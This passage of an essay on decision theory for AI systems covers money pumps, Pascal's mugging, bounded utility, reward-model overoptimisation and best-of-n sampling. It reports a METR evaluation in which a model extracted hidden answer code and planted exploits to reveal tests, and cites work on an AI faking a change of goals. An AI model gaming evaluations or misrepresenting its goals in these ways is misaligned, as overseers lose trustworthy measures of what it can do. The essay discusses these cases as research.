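One commenter objected that at least one simple theorem rules out cyclic preferences, and that a short description of a theorem can't list every assumption. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that avoiding cyclic preferences is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether anyone had made a serious mistake.

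The best reply comes from John Wentworth and David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents* (2023). Wentworth had argued four years earlier that incomplete preferences were harmless, but had since changed his mind. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If they can't switch directly from mushroom to pepperoni, they get stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

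They can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John and David each agree to give up their veto with a certain probability, and they choose the two probabilities so that they expect to eat anchovy exactly as often as before, but pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that has them gains by completing them. A designer or a training process could also complete them for the agent.

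They admit that the argument isn't rigorous. John and David have to be far-sighted when they sign and short-sighted when they trade, and they need the same beliefs about which offers will come. The pair also refuses every trade across a gap, but Thornley's agent doesn't have to. It could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, and its rule would stop it from going back to mushroom. It could therefore get some of the benefit without completing its preferences. The reply works well against a committee whose members hold vetoes, but it is less convincing against a single agent that can choose freely across its gaps.

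### How strong is the pressure to avoid exploitation?

Even if violating any of the axioms exposed an agent to a money pump, an AI system might still violate some of them. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has the same cyclic preferences as the academic. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because few people exploit it. An exploiter has to know the board's preferences, have the right goods to trade and think the effort worthwhile. A fraudster can also cheat an agent with perfectly consistent preferences by giving it false information.

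Obeying the axioms also takes effort that an AI system could spend on other things, such as understanding finance. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed model of the world takes more computation than any machine can supply. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but argues that a powerful AI may still look coherent to people because they wouldn't be able to spot its inconsistencies.

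These objections are compatible with a weaker conclusion, that pressure to be competent should push systems towards maximising expected utility mostly in the situations they meet often. Systems rarely meet offers of a one-in-a-trillion chance at an astronomical reward, so the argument supports few predictions about how they would respond to one.

The money-pump argument also doesn't show what the system values. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. This could be a money pump, or the agent might value a banana most at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. If we can assign any utilities we like, we can describe any behaviour as maximising something. Gustafsson rules out such descriptions by counting outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. That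 may work as a theory of rationality, but we need independent evidence about an AI's goals to predict its behaviour. In particular, the argument doesn't establish whether the AI's utility has an upper limit, and a mugger can be sure of swaying its decision by promising enough only if there is no limit.

### Protection against sure losses only

An agent with unbounded utility can obey all four axioms of expected utility theory and still lose everything to a stranger's promises, even though defenders recommend the theory as protection against exploitation. The agent calculates that a large enough promise is worth paying for, and it doesn't suffer a sure loss because the promise might be true.

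Suppose a thousand unrelated strangers each ask an agent for 1,000 units of utility and promise 2 × 10¹⁵ in return. The agent thinks each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of delivering, so each offer has an expected return of 2,000 units. If it maximises expected utility, it accepts every offer and gives away a million units in total, with about a one-in-a-billion chance that any of the strangers delivers.

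Gustafsson finds only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity, the remaining axiom. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid some harm at any probability above zero, whether 10 per cent or one in a billion. Each payment removes some risk, so the agent has no sure loss. An agent that obeys continuity but has unbounded utility won't do this for a fixed harm, but for every probability above zero there is some harm large enough that it would pay the penny. If the first agent's behaviour is a defect, the second agent seems to have much the same defect.

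Competition and training penalise a system's losses, regardless of which axioms it obeys. If they are strong enough to remove cyclic preferences, they should also remove a habit of paying Pascal's muggers, provided the system meets muggers often enough. They would then favour systems that have bounded utility or ignore tiny probabilities. Self-correction wouldn't help in the same way, because the agent has no reason to regard its payments as a mistake.

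An agent that maximises expected utility needn't be easy to exploit. It would give a stranger £100 only if this were the best way to use £100 in pursuit of a vast payoff, which it almost certainly isn't. But the agent would still spend the money on whichever long shot it rated highest, and its estimate of that option's value is likely to be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

### Could an AI make itself immune?

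Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI might change its own utility function to escape such offers. They imagine an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips. A stranger claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips everywhere unless the AI gives him a small amount of resources. Even a probability of 10⁻¹² that he is telling the truth could be enough to make the AI give in. It could refuse if it changed its utility function so that giving in no longer had the highest expected utility.

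An agent normally has a strong reason to leave its goals alone. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to thumbtacks will judge the switch by how many paperclips result. Miller and colleagues therefore set three conditions for most cases of self-modification:

- The AI expects the change to produce a better result by its old utility function.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

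Deterrence can satisfy all three. Omohundro suggested in 2008 that an agent might add a term to its utility function that favours costly revenge, to deter attacks. Similarly, a mugger who can see that threats won't work has no reason to make them.

However, the AI has to judge the change by its old utility function, which is still unbounded. Suppose that paying the mugger lowers utility by 1,000, that a threat has a probability of 10⁻¹² of being genuine, and that the threatened harm is 2 × 10¹⁵. Refusing then lowers expected utility by 2,000. Immunity is worthwhile if it makes the chance that the mugger threatens anyway less than one half, which seems achievable. But if the harm is 10³⁰, refusing lowers expected utility by 10¹⁸, and the chance has to be below 10⁻¹⁵, but no AI could be that sure of what a stranger will do. The AI is therefore least likely to choose immunity to the threats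 that most need deterring.

Promises are even harder to handle than threats, because deterring a threat can prevent the harm, while refusing a promised reward just forfeits the expected gain. By its old utility function, the AI has no reason to make itself immune to an offer it considers a good deal, unless refusing would somehow lead to better offers.

Miller and colleagues also describe practical obstacles to an AI changing its goals. An AI gains most by convincing others that its goals have changed when they haven't, so others will demand evidence that is hard to fake. They may suspect that a hidden program will later restore the old goals, and the changed AI must itself guard against such a program. Extortion is also hard to define. A rule against giving in to demands must still let the AI pay $3.95 for a coffee, even though the barista won't hand it over without payment. An AI that quickly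 becomes far more powerful than everyone else has little reason to change its goals, because it doesn't depend on how others treat it.

### Three kinds of system

How extreme payoffs can mislead a real system depends on how it makes its choices. A planner that explicitly computes expected utility can be misled both by tiny probabilities of vast payoffs and by errors in its own estimates. If a delivery robot scores every outcome between 0 and 100, no outcome can have a payoff of 10¹⁵, but the robot's search can still favour plans that its model wrongly scores near 100.

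A policy trained by reinforcement learning may not compute expected utility at all, even though its training increased expected reward. Training uses only the episodes that occur. If a huge reward has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each episode, it has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 episodes, and a reward that never appears usually has no effect on the policy. A stranger's promise of a huge reward would sway such a policy only if training had taught it to act on promises. Errors in the reward are a more serious concern, because training reinforces whatever the system did in an episode that gets an enormous score by mistake.

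A language model trained only to predict text has no stable utility function. Its choices can change with the wording of a question, so a trader might well get it to accept a series of trades that ends where it began. If a mugger made it an offer, it might calculate the expected utility and recommend paying, or it might call the offer a scam. Further training on human ratings exposes it to the reward model's errors, including the heavy-tailed errors that cause catastrophic Goodhart. Developers can also put the model inside a program that asks it for a thousand plans, scores them and carries out the one with the highest score. That program is subject to the optimizer's curse even if the language model isn't maximising anything.

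## What do tests on trained systems show?

Developers already use best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This method is convenient for studying proxies because increasing n optimises the proxy harder without further training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning to measure how hard one can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. With both methods, true value first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation.

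Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its score, the "gold" score, as the true value V. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these choices to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy.

### The fitted curves

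If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas describe the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

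The divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly as n increases. Reaching a peak at 5 nats would take about 400 answers, and losing the whole gain would take about 1.3 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and so held up better. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the language model five times as large hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

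The design leaves out errors caused by the gap between what human raters choose and what people want. The models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues advise against extrapolating to systems that could.

The rise and fall also appears in other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

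### Are reward scores heavy-tailed?

A fall in true value could come from heavy-tailed errors, which catastrophic Goodhart requires. Kwa and colleagues looked for these errors in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, then used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

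The tests used two standard tools to check how heavy the tails of the scores were. A Q–Q plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a reference distribution. The points lie on a straight line if the distribution fits, and bend upwards at the top if the scores have a heavier tail. The Hill estimator takes the k largest scores, divides each by the (k+1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. As k varies, the average settles near 1/a if the scores follow a power law with a tail of 1/xᵃ, but doesn't settle if the tail is light.

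The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier on the exponential Q–Q plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range, which would match a power law of 1/x⁵, but it fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's text, because a real base policy writes sentences rather than random tokens.

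Both tools have limitations. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, but adding a constant to every score changes the Hill estimate. The estimate also drifts towards zero for a log-normal distribution, even though that distribution is heavy-tailed. More importantly, a sample can miss rare events. If a chatbot writes a garbled string one time in a million and the reward model gives it an enormous score, a sample of 16,000 texts has a 98 per cent chance of missing it.

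Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for high-scoring text, running 1,000 steps of a faster version of a method that finds inputs that break a chatbot's safety training. The best text they found scored only 2.24, and Llama had about a 1 in 10⁵⁸² chance of writing it.

They worked out what a policy would gain by producing this text 1 per cent of the time and otherwise copying Llama. The divergence is 13.35 nats. The paper reports a gain in average reward of 0.0257, but the numbers it prints give

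0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) ≈ 0.019.

The calculation gives exactly the printed answer if Llama's average reward was −0.3329, so the paper is probably missing a minus sign. The gain is tiny either way. Keeping only the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary texts would produce the same divergence and, if the scores are normally distributed, raise the average by more than 4.6 standard deviations. The text that the search found would have to score over a million for a policy to gain one point from it at a divergence of 0.001 nats.

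These results are good evidence that neither model has extreme scores that are easy to reach. Extreme scores could still exist, because the search covered only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. The results also concern the proxy U, not the error X. If U is light-tailed, X usually is too, but extreme true values could in principle cancel out extreme errors.

### Why true value falls even with light tails

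Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value can't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stops helping. The error is then largest among answers that are too long, so it depends on true value.

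Kwa and colleagues also favour dependence as the explanation, but they don't rule out two others. A better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones don't.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out what happens when answers are simply right or wrong and both groups have normally distributed scores. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the right answers beats the highest score among the wrong ones. With few answers, the group with the higher mean tends to win. With many, the group with the larger spread wins, because the highest of n normal draws lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. If right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, the two maxima are level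 at roughly

n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Right answers score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and both sets of scores have light tails. The formula gives n ≈ 7. The highest-scoring of two answers is right 66 per cent of the time, and the highest-scoring of four about 73 per cent. The highest-scoring of 100 is right a little over 40 per cent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 only about 9 per cent.

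Real reward models often show this pattern. Yano and colleagues paired problems with language models in 2,878 combinations and scored 10,000 answers from each, using six recent reward models that rank highly on a standard benchmark. Right answers had a higher mean score, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found such failures to be rare. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers was right less often than the average answer.

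With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers was less accurate than choosing one at random, by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B.

Those three cases are better evidence about the cause than Gao and colleagues' curves. If errors were independent of true value, selection would never do worse than a random pick. It did worse here, so the errors must depend on true value. Starling-7B is also apparently the model whose scores on Llama's text looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues.

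The shape of the score distribution is a poor guide to whether best-of-n will fail. Gui and colleagues tried to predict when limiting n would help. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores did worse than chance. Ordinary ranking accuracy, which is how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, did very well. So did their own measure, which requires knowing which top-scoring answers are right.

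The two papers from 2026 disagree less than they seem to, because Yano and colleagues had 10,000 answers per problem and Gui and colleagues had 32. Gui and colleagues prove that if a defect affects only the top fraction δ of answers, it can change the average result of best-of-n by at most n × δ times the range of true values. At n = 32, a defect in the top one in a thousand can therefore change the average by at most 3.2% of that range. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, errors with a power-law tail with a very high exponent kept improving the result up to n = 512, although in theory the gain must eventually disappear, so improvement up to one value of n doesn't guarantee improvement at larger values.

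Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, tested three small language models with several reward models and found that accuracy typically rose and then fell as n increased to 1,024. They also report that rewards are heavy-tailed for some questions and light-tailed for others. However, their scores run from 0 to 1, and by "heavy-tailed" they mean that many answers score close to 1, so this finding is not evidence about rare, enormous errors.

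Best-of-n is also a mild test for catastrophic Goodhart, because it can make an answer at most n times as frequent. Raising a string's frequency from one in a million to one in a thousand takes n = 1,000 and a divergence of 5.9 nats, while a policy that targets only that string can do it with 0.006 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of ln n for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones but not power laws. Good behaviour under best-of-n is therefore weak evidence about a system that can target the reward model's errors.

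### When exploits move the measure

A recent evaluation shows how far a capable system can raise a measure without any single extreme score. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer, and in others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. The estimate depends on how one counts these attempts:

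| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust, and considers its tasks unreliable at the top of this range. If we take true value to be the ability to do the work as intended, changing the scoring rule changed the proxy by a factor of more than 20 for the same model.

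This is an example of Goodhart's law, but it isn't evidence of a heavy tail. Each run is scored as a success or a failure, so any one result can be wrong by at most one success. The estimate changes so much because few of the tasks are very long, so a handful of different results on them has a large effect.

### The optimizer's curse inside a learning agent

Reward models aren't the only place where a trained system selects for error. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, builds the optimizer's curse into every update. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, it moves that estimate towards

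r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum is too high on average, and the agent copies the excess into its estimate for the earlier situation. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the problem in 1993.

In Q-learning the excess can accumulate. Suppose every situation offers ten actions, nothing ever earns a reward, and each estimate carries fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each maximum adds the 1.54 that Smith and Winkler calculated for ten options, so the average overestimate b settles where

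b = γ × (b + 1.54).

With γ = 0.99, b is about 152, although every true value is zero. This is close to a worst case, because an agent with a simple table of estimates can average out its noise over many visits. A neural network that generalises from limited data, however, keeps some of its errors.

Overestimates can do harm only when they differ between actions, as they do in practice. Hado van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver showed in 2015 that DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, greatly overestimated its future scores in some games, and that in two of them its play got worse as the overestimates grew. Their remedy, double Q-learning, picks the best action with one set of estimates and values it with another, so the error that made an action look best has less influence on its estimated value.

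An agent that keeps acting as it learns can correct some of its overestimates, because it tries the actions it overrates and gets lower payoffs than it expected. An agent that learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour cannot correct its estimates this way. They are least accurate for actions that rarely appear in the record, and the agent tends to choose those actions when it picks the one with the highest estimate.

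### Do language models take long shots?

The tests so far concern errors in estimated value. Much less is known about how trained systems respond to a stated tiny probability of a vast payoff. Several studies have tested language models on choices between ordinary gambles, but no published study seems to report how often a model gives up a sure gain for an offer like Pascal's mugger's.

Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, gave language models a range of risky scenarios and found that prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people depart from expected utility, often predicts the models' choices. People take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and, as *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) notes in its review of the field, they give low probabilities too much weight. Payne also found that much of the variation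 in the models' appetite for risk depends on the context in which the choice appears.

A model that followed prospect theory even at tiny probabilities would be more easily misled by improbable, extreme payoffs than an agent that maximises expected winnings. With one published set of parameters for Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, a one-in-a-million chance is weighted as if it were about one in 1,300. The model would then give up a sure $1 for a one-in-a-million chance of about $3,500, whereas an agent maximising expected winnings would require more than $1 million. But those parameters describe ordinary gambles, and Kahneman and Tversky observed that people either overweight very unlikely events or ignore them altogether.

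Other results suggest that models are cautious. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with people from Nanjing and Hong Kong and found both models more risk-averse. It used a standard family of utility functions in which a single number, r, sets the degree of risk aversion. Whether this risk aversion protects against a mugger depends on r. If r is above 1, utility has an upper bound, and some offers are too improbable for any prize to make them worthwhile. If r is one half, utility is the square root of the sum won, and a large enough prize can make any offer worthwhile, however improbable. For example, a one-in-a-million chance would have to pay more than $1 trillion to beat a certain $1.

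No single formula is likely to describe how these models choose, either. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, over gambles with three possible outcomes. Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory matched these preferences, so formulas fitted to ordinary gambles are a weak basis for predicting how such a model would respond to a mugger's offer.

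## Should the utility function or the decision rule be changed?

Designers who want an AI system to refuse Pascal's mugger can limit how much it values any outcome or change how it weighs small probabilities. Any change that works will also make the system turn down some offers that look excellent. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life.

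Suppose a person who is due to die tonight holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each swap makes the prize ten times as large and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person will almost certainly die tonight.

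A theory of choice can respond in three ways:

- A reckless theory accepts the last ticket. For any sure payoff and any probability above zero, it holds that some finite prize makes the gamble better.
- A timid theory refuses one of the swaps. At some point it holds that no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in probability.
- A non-transitive theory holds that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

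Every theory is at least one of timid, reckless and intransitive. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability. A series of such changes, each an improvement, therefore leads from the sure payoff to a gamble with any chance of winning above zero, however small. If the theory is also transitive, that final gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

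A non-transitive agent might pay a small fee for each of the 50,000 swaps and another to get its first ticket back, so most of the debate is about the other two options. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper bound and timid if it has one. For example, an agent that values n years at n/(n + 1,000) takes six swaps and stops with a 0.994 probability of a million years. It refuses ten million years at a probability of 0.993, and would refuse any larger prize at that probability.

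### The case for fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the reckless option, which it calls fanaticism. In its main example, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One would buy bed nets and certainly save one life. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The donation has a tiny chance of making this research succeed and so bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. If value adds up across lives, donating to the research has the higher expected value even when that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. The same is true for a large enough finite number of lives.

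Wilkinson concedes that this is counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments resembles the devil's swaps. Another adapts an old objection from population ethics. If an agent's utility has an upper bound and depends on all the good in history, its choices today can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. If enough Egyptians flourished, the agent's utility may already be close to the bound, so helping hundreds of millions of poor people now would add almost nothing to it. Wilkinson defends this argument against later objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

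He also doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one study he cites, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

This is a fair point, but it also weakens the argument from the devil's swaps, because judging each swap to be an improvement also relies on intuition about vast numbers and small differences in probability. Wilkinson's donor also knows the odds, whereas a real system would have to estimate them. If it ranked many long shots by its own estimates, the optimizer's curse means it would tend to pick one it had badly overrated. Fanaticism could therefore be correct for an agent with accurate probabilities and still be a bad rule for a machine that makes mistakes.

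### Do infinite lotteries force a bound?

Beckstead and Thomas also give an argument against recklessness that doesn't depend on intuitions about tiny probabilities. It uses two independent St. Petersburg games, A and B, each paying 2ⁿ units of utility with probability 1/2ⁿ. If B has been played and paid 1,024 units, an agent with unbounded utility would give up those units for a turn at A, whose expected utility is infinite. The agent would make this trade whatever B had paid, yet before either game is played it has no reason to prefer A to B.

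The agent can lose from this. If it holds A, it has no reason to refuse a free swap for B. Once it learns what B paid, it will pay 100 units to swap back, so it ends up with A again but 100 units poorer. An agent that foresaw this would refuse the first swap, but would then be treating two identical games differently.

The problem isn't confined to expected utility theory. If a theory is reckless, we can start with any payoff x₀ and find an x₁ such that a ½ chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, then an x₂ such that a ¼ chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A lottery that pays each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is at least as good as any one of those chances alone, so it is better than every prize it can pay. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a reckless theory must give up one of two principles:

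- A gamble that is better than every possible outcome of another gamble is better than that other gamble.
- A gamble whose outcome is at least as good as another's, whatever happens, is at least as good as the other.

An agent that maximises expected utility and keeps both principles therefore needs an upper bound on its utility. A defender of unbounded utility can reply that no real lottery has infinitely many prizes, which is reasonable for a program with a short list of possible outcomes. The reply is less convincing for an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, as in de Blanc's proof, because that agent faces infinitely many possible outcomes whenever it acts.

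Awkwardly, a reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. If some finite prize makes a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning it better than a sure payoff, an infinite prize does too.

### How much does a bound protect?

Let the status quo have a utility of 0 and let B now stand for the upper bound. An act that costs c and has probability p of paying off gains at most p × B − c, so the agent can refuse it, whatever the promised prize, unless

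p > c/B.

Suppose an agent must give up 1,000 units of utility to take a gamble. If its utility function is bounded at 10¹⁵, it will still accept for a large enough prize at any probability above one in a trillion. Lowering the bound to one million raises that threshold to one in 1,000, but the agent then treats the best possible outcome as only a thousand times as good as the loss is bad. If that outcome were really a billion times as good, the agent would be wrong to refuse a one-in-2,000 chance of it.

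A bound can also create new long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good but can't rule out a cover-up. Suppose that if the past was good, the world is so close to the bound that a benefit for everyone alive adds only 10⁻⁹ to utility. Suppose also that there is a one-in-100,000 chance that the past was terrible, in which case helping a few people would add 10⁻³. Helping the few then has an expected gain of 10⁻⁸, ten times that of benefiting everyone, so the agent chooses it even though the past was almost certainly good.

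An upper bound on utility doesn't protect against threats, so the utility function needs a lower bound as well. Beckstead and Thomas find lower bounds especially hard to accept, since additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. An agent near its lower bound would also take almost any risk of making things worse for a small chance of improving them.

In machine learning, developers usually impose a bound through reward clipping, which replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. The developers of DQN, the system that learned to play Atari games, counted every reward above 1 as 1 and every reward below −1 as −1. Clipping keeps training stable, but large and small gains can then count the same.

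Kwa and colleagues' stock-trading agent shows how clipping can do harm when the extreme values are real. Suppose a strategy earns $1,000 on 99 per cent of days and loses $1 million on the rest, for an average loss of $9,010 a day. If the developers clip daily rewards at $10,000 in either direction, the strategy appears to earn 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 10,000 = $890 a day. The agent therefore learns to run a strategy that will ruin its owner.

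### Ignoring small probabilities

Designers could tell the agent to ignore improbable outcomes instead of limiting utility. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714 as an answer to the St. Petersburg problem he had raised, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it. With a cut-off of one in a million, the agent gives no weight to a mugger's promise that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kept.

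Whether the rule ignores a prospect depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Suppose an agent draws one ticket at random in a raffle with two million tickets, half of which win the same prize. If "winning" is one outcome, it has a probability of ½. If winning with each ticket is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in two million, and the agent ignores them all. Ten years of happy life could likewise unfold in countless slightly different ways, and the probability of each could fall below any cut-off.

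The effect of a probability cut-off also depends on how the agent groups its choices. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that saves 1 unit of utility but has a one-in-10-million chance of causing an accident that reduces utility by a billion units. The expected loss from an accident is 100 units a trip, but its probability is below the cut-off, so the robot ignores it and takes the shortcut every time. After 10 million trips, the chance of at least one accident is about 63 per cent. If the robot had assessed all the trips as a single decision, it would have counted that risk and avoided the shortcut.

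The philosopher Petra Kosonen holds that discounting small probabilities protects against cases like Pascal's mugging but does not remove the argument for giving great weight to the far future (*Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*).

To solve the problem of dividing outcomes, Beckstead and Thomas ignore the tails of the distribution instead of individual outcomes. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, the agent disregards a very good payoff if the chance of getting at least that much is below the cut-off, and a very bad one if the chance of getting that or worse is below it. It uses the tails only to break ties. The chances of all the winning raffle tickets are now added together, so the prize stays in the calculation.

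The repaired rule still gives strange results near the cut-off. It ranks a chance just below the cut-off of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives no higher than a very slightly larger chance, just above it, of creating one. An agent with unbounded utility also remains easy to exploit above the cut-off. If a stranger's promise has a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of being kept, the stranger can still get the agent to do anything by promising a large enough prize.

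### A cut-off based on the machine's own reliability

Any cut-off can seem arbitrary. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes setting it at the probability that the AI's reasoning has failed, whether from a hardware fault, corrupted software, false perceptions or deception. Developers could estimate this probability from component failure rates and past errors. Razdan suggests it might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system.

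He argues that if a hypothesis is less likely than such a failure, the failure will be a better explanation of any evidence for the hypothesis, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the hypothesis.

Razdan's argument holds only when a malfunction would make the evidence about as likely as the hypothesis does. For example, any particular sequence of 40 coin tosses has a prior probability of about 10⁻¹², which is below the cut-off, yet a system that watches the tosses should believe the sequence it sees. A malfunction might make it see any of about a trillion sequences, so the observation favours a working camera by roughly 10¹⁰ to 1.

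A hypothesis can also matter to a decision even if it is less likely than a malfunction. If a malfunction would be equally bad whatever the agent does, it gives the agent no reason to prefer either option. A one-in-10¹¹ chance of disaster under one option could still be a reason to choose the other.

A more practical problem is that better engineering lowers the cut-off and so exposes the system to more muggers. Razdan recommends committees of independent agents because a majority would rarely fail at once. If three agents each fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. If the agents' utility is unbounded, the committee could accept a mugger's offer that each member would refuse alone.

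Counting deception as a failure creates the opposite problem. Strangers deceive people far more often than one time in 10 billion. If the cut-off were therefore raised to one in 1,000, the system would ignore a one-in-2,000 chance of a fatal accident. In response to a similar worry, Razdan argues that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than cognitive failure, and that specialised safety analyses can use other thresholds. The first point no longer holds if the chance of failure includes ordinary deception.

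Razdan's proposal, which builds on Smith's work, also needs Smith's probability threshold to be fixed. According to Wilkinson, though, Smith prefers to set the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever a lottery has finitely many outcomes. An agent that did this would still pay Pascal's mugger, who offers only a few outcomes. Razdan hasn't yet tested how a fixed threshold would affect an agent's performance.

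### When ordinary gambles become better at every level

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) starts from a much weaker rule than maximising expected utility. The rule forbids choosing an option only if another option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of payoff, and more likely to reach some level.

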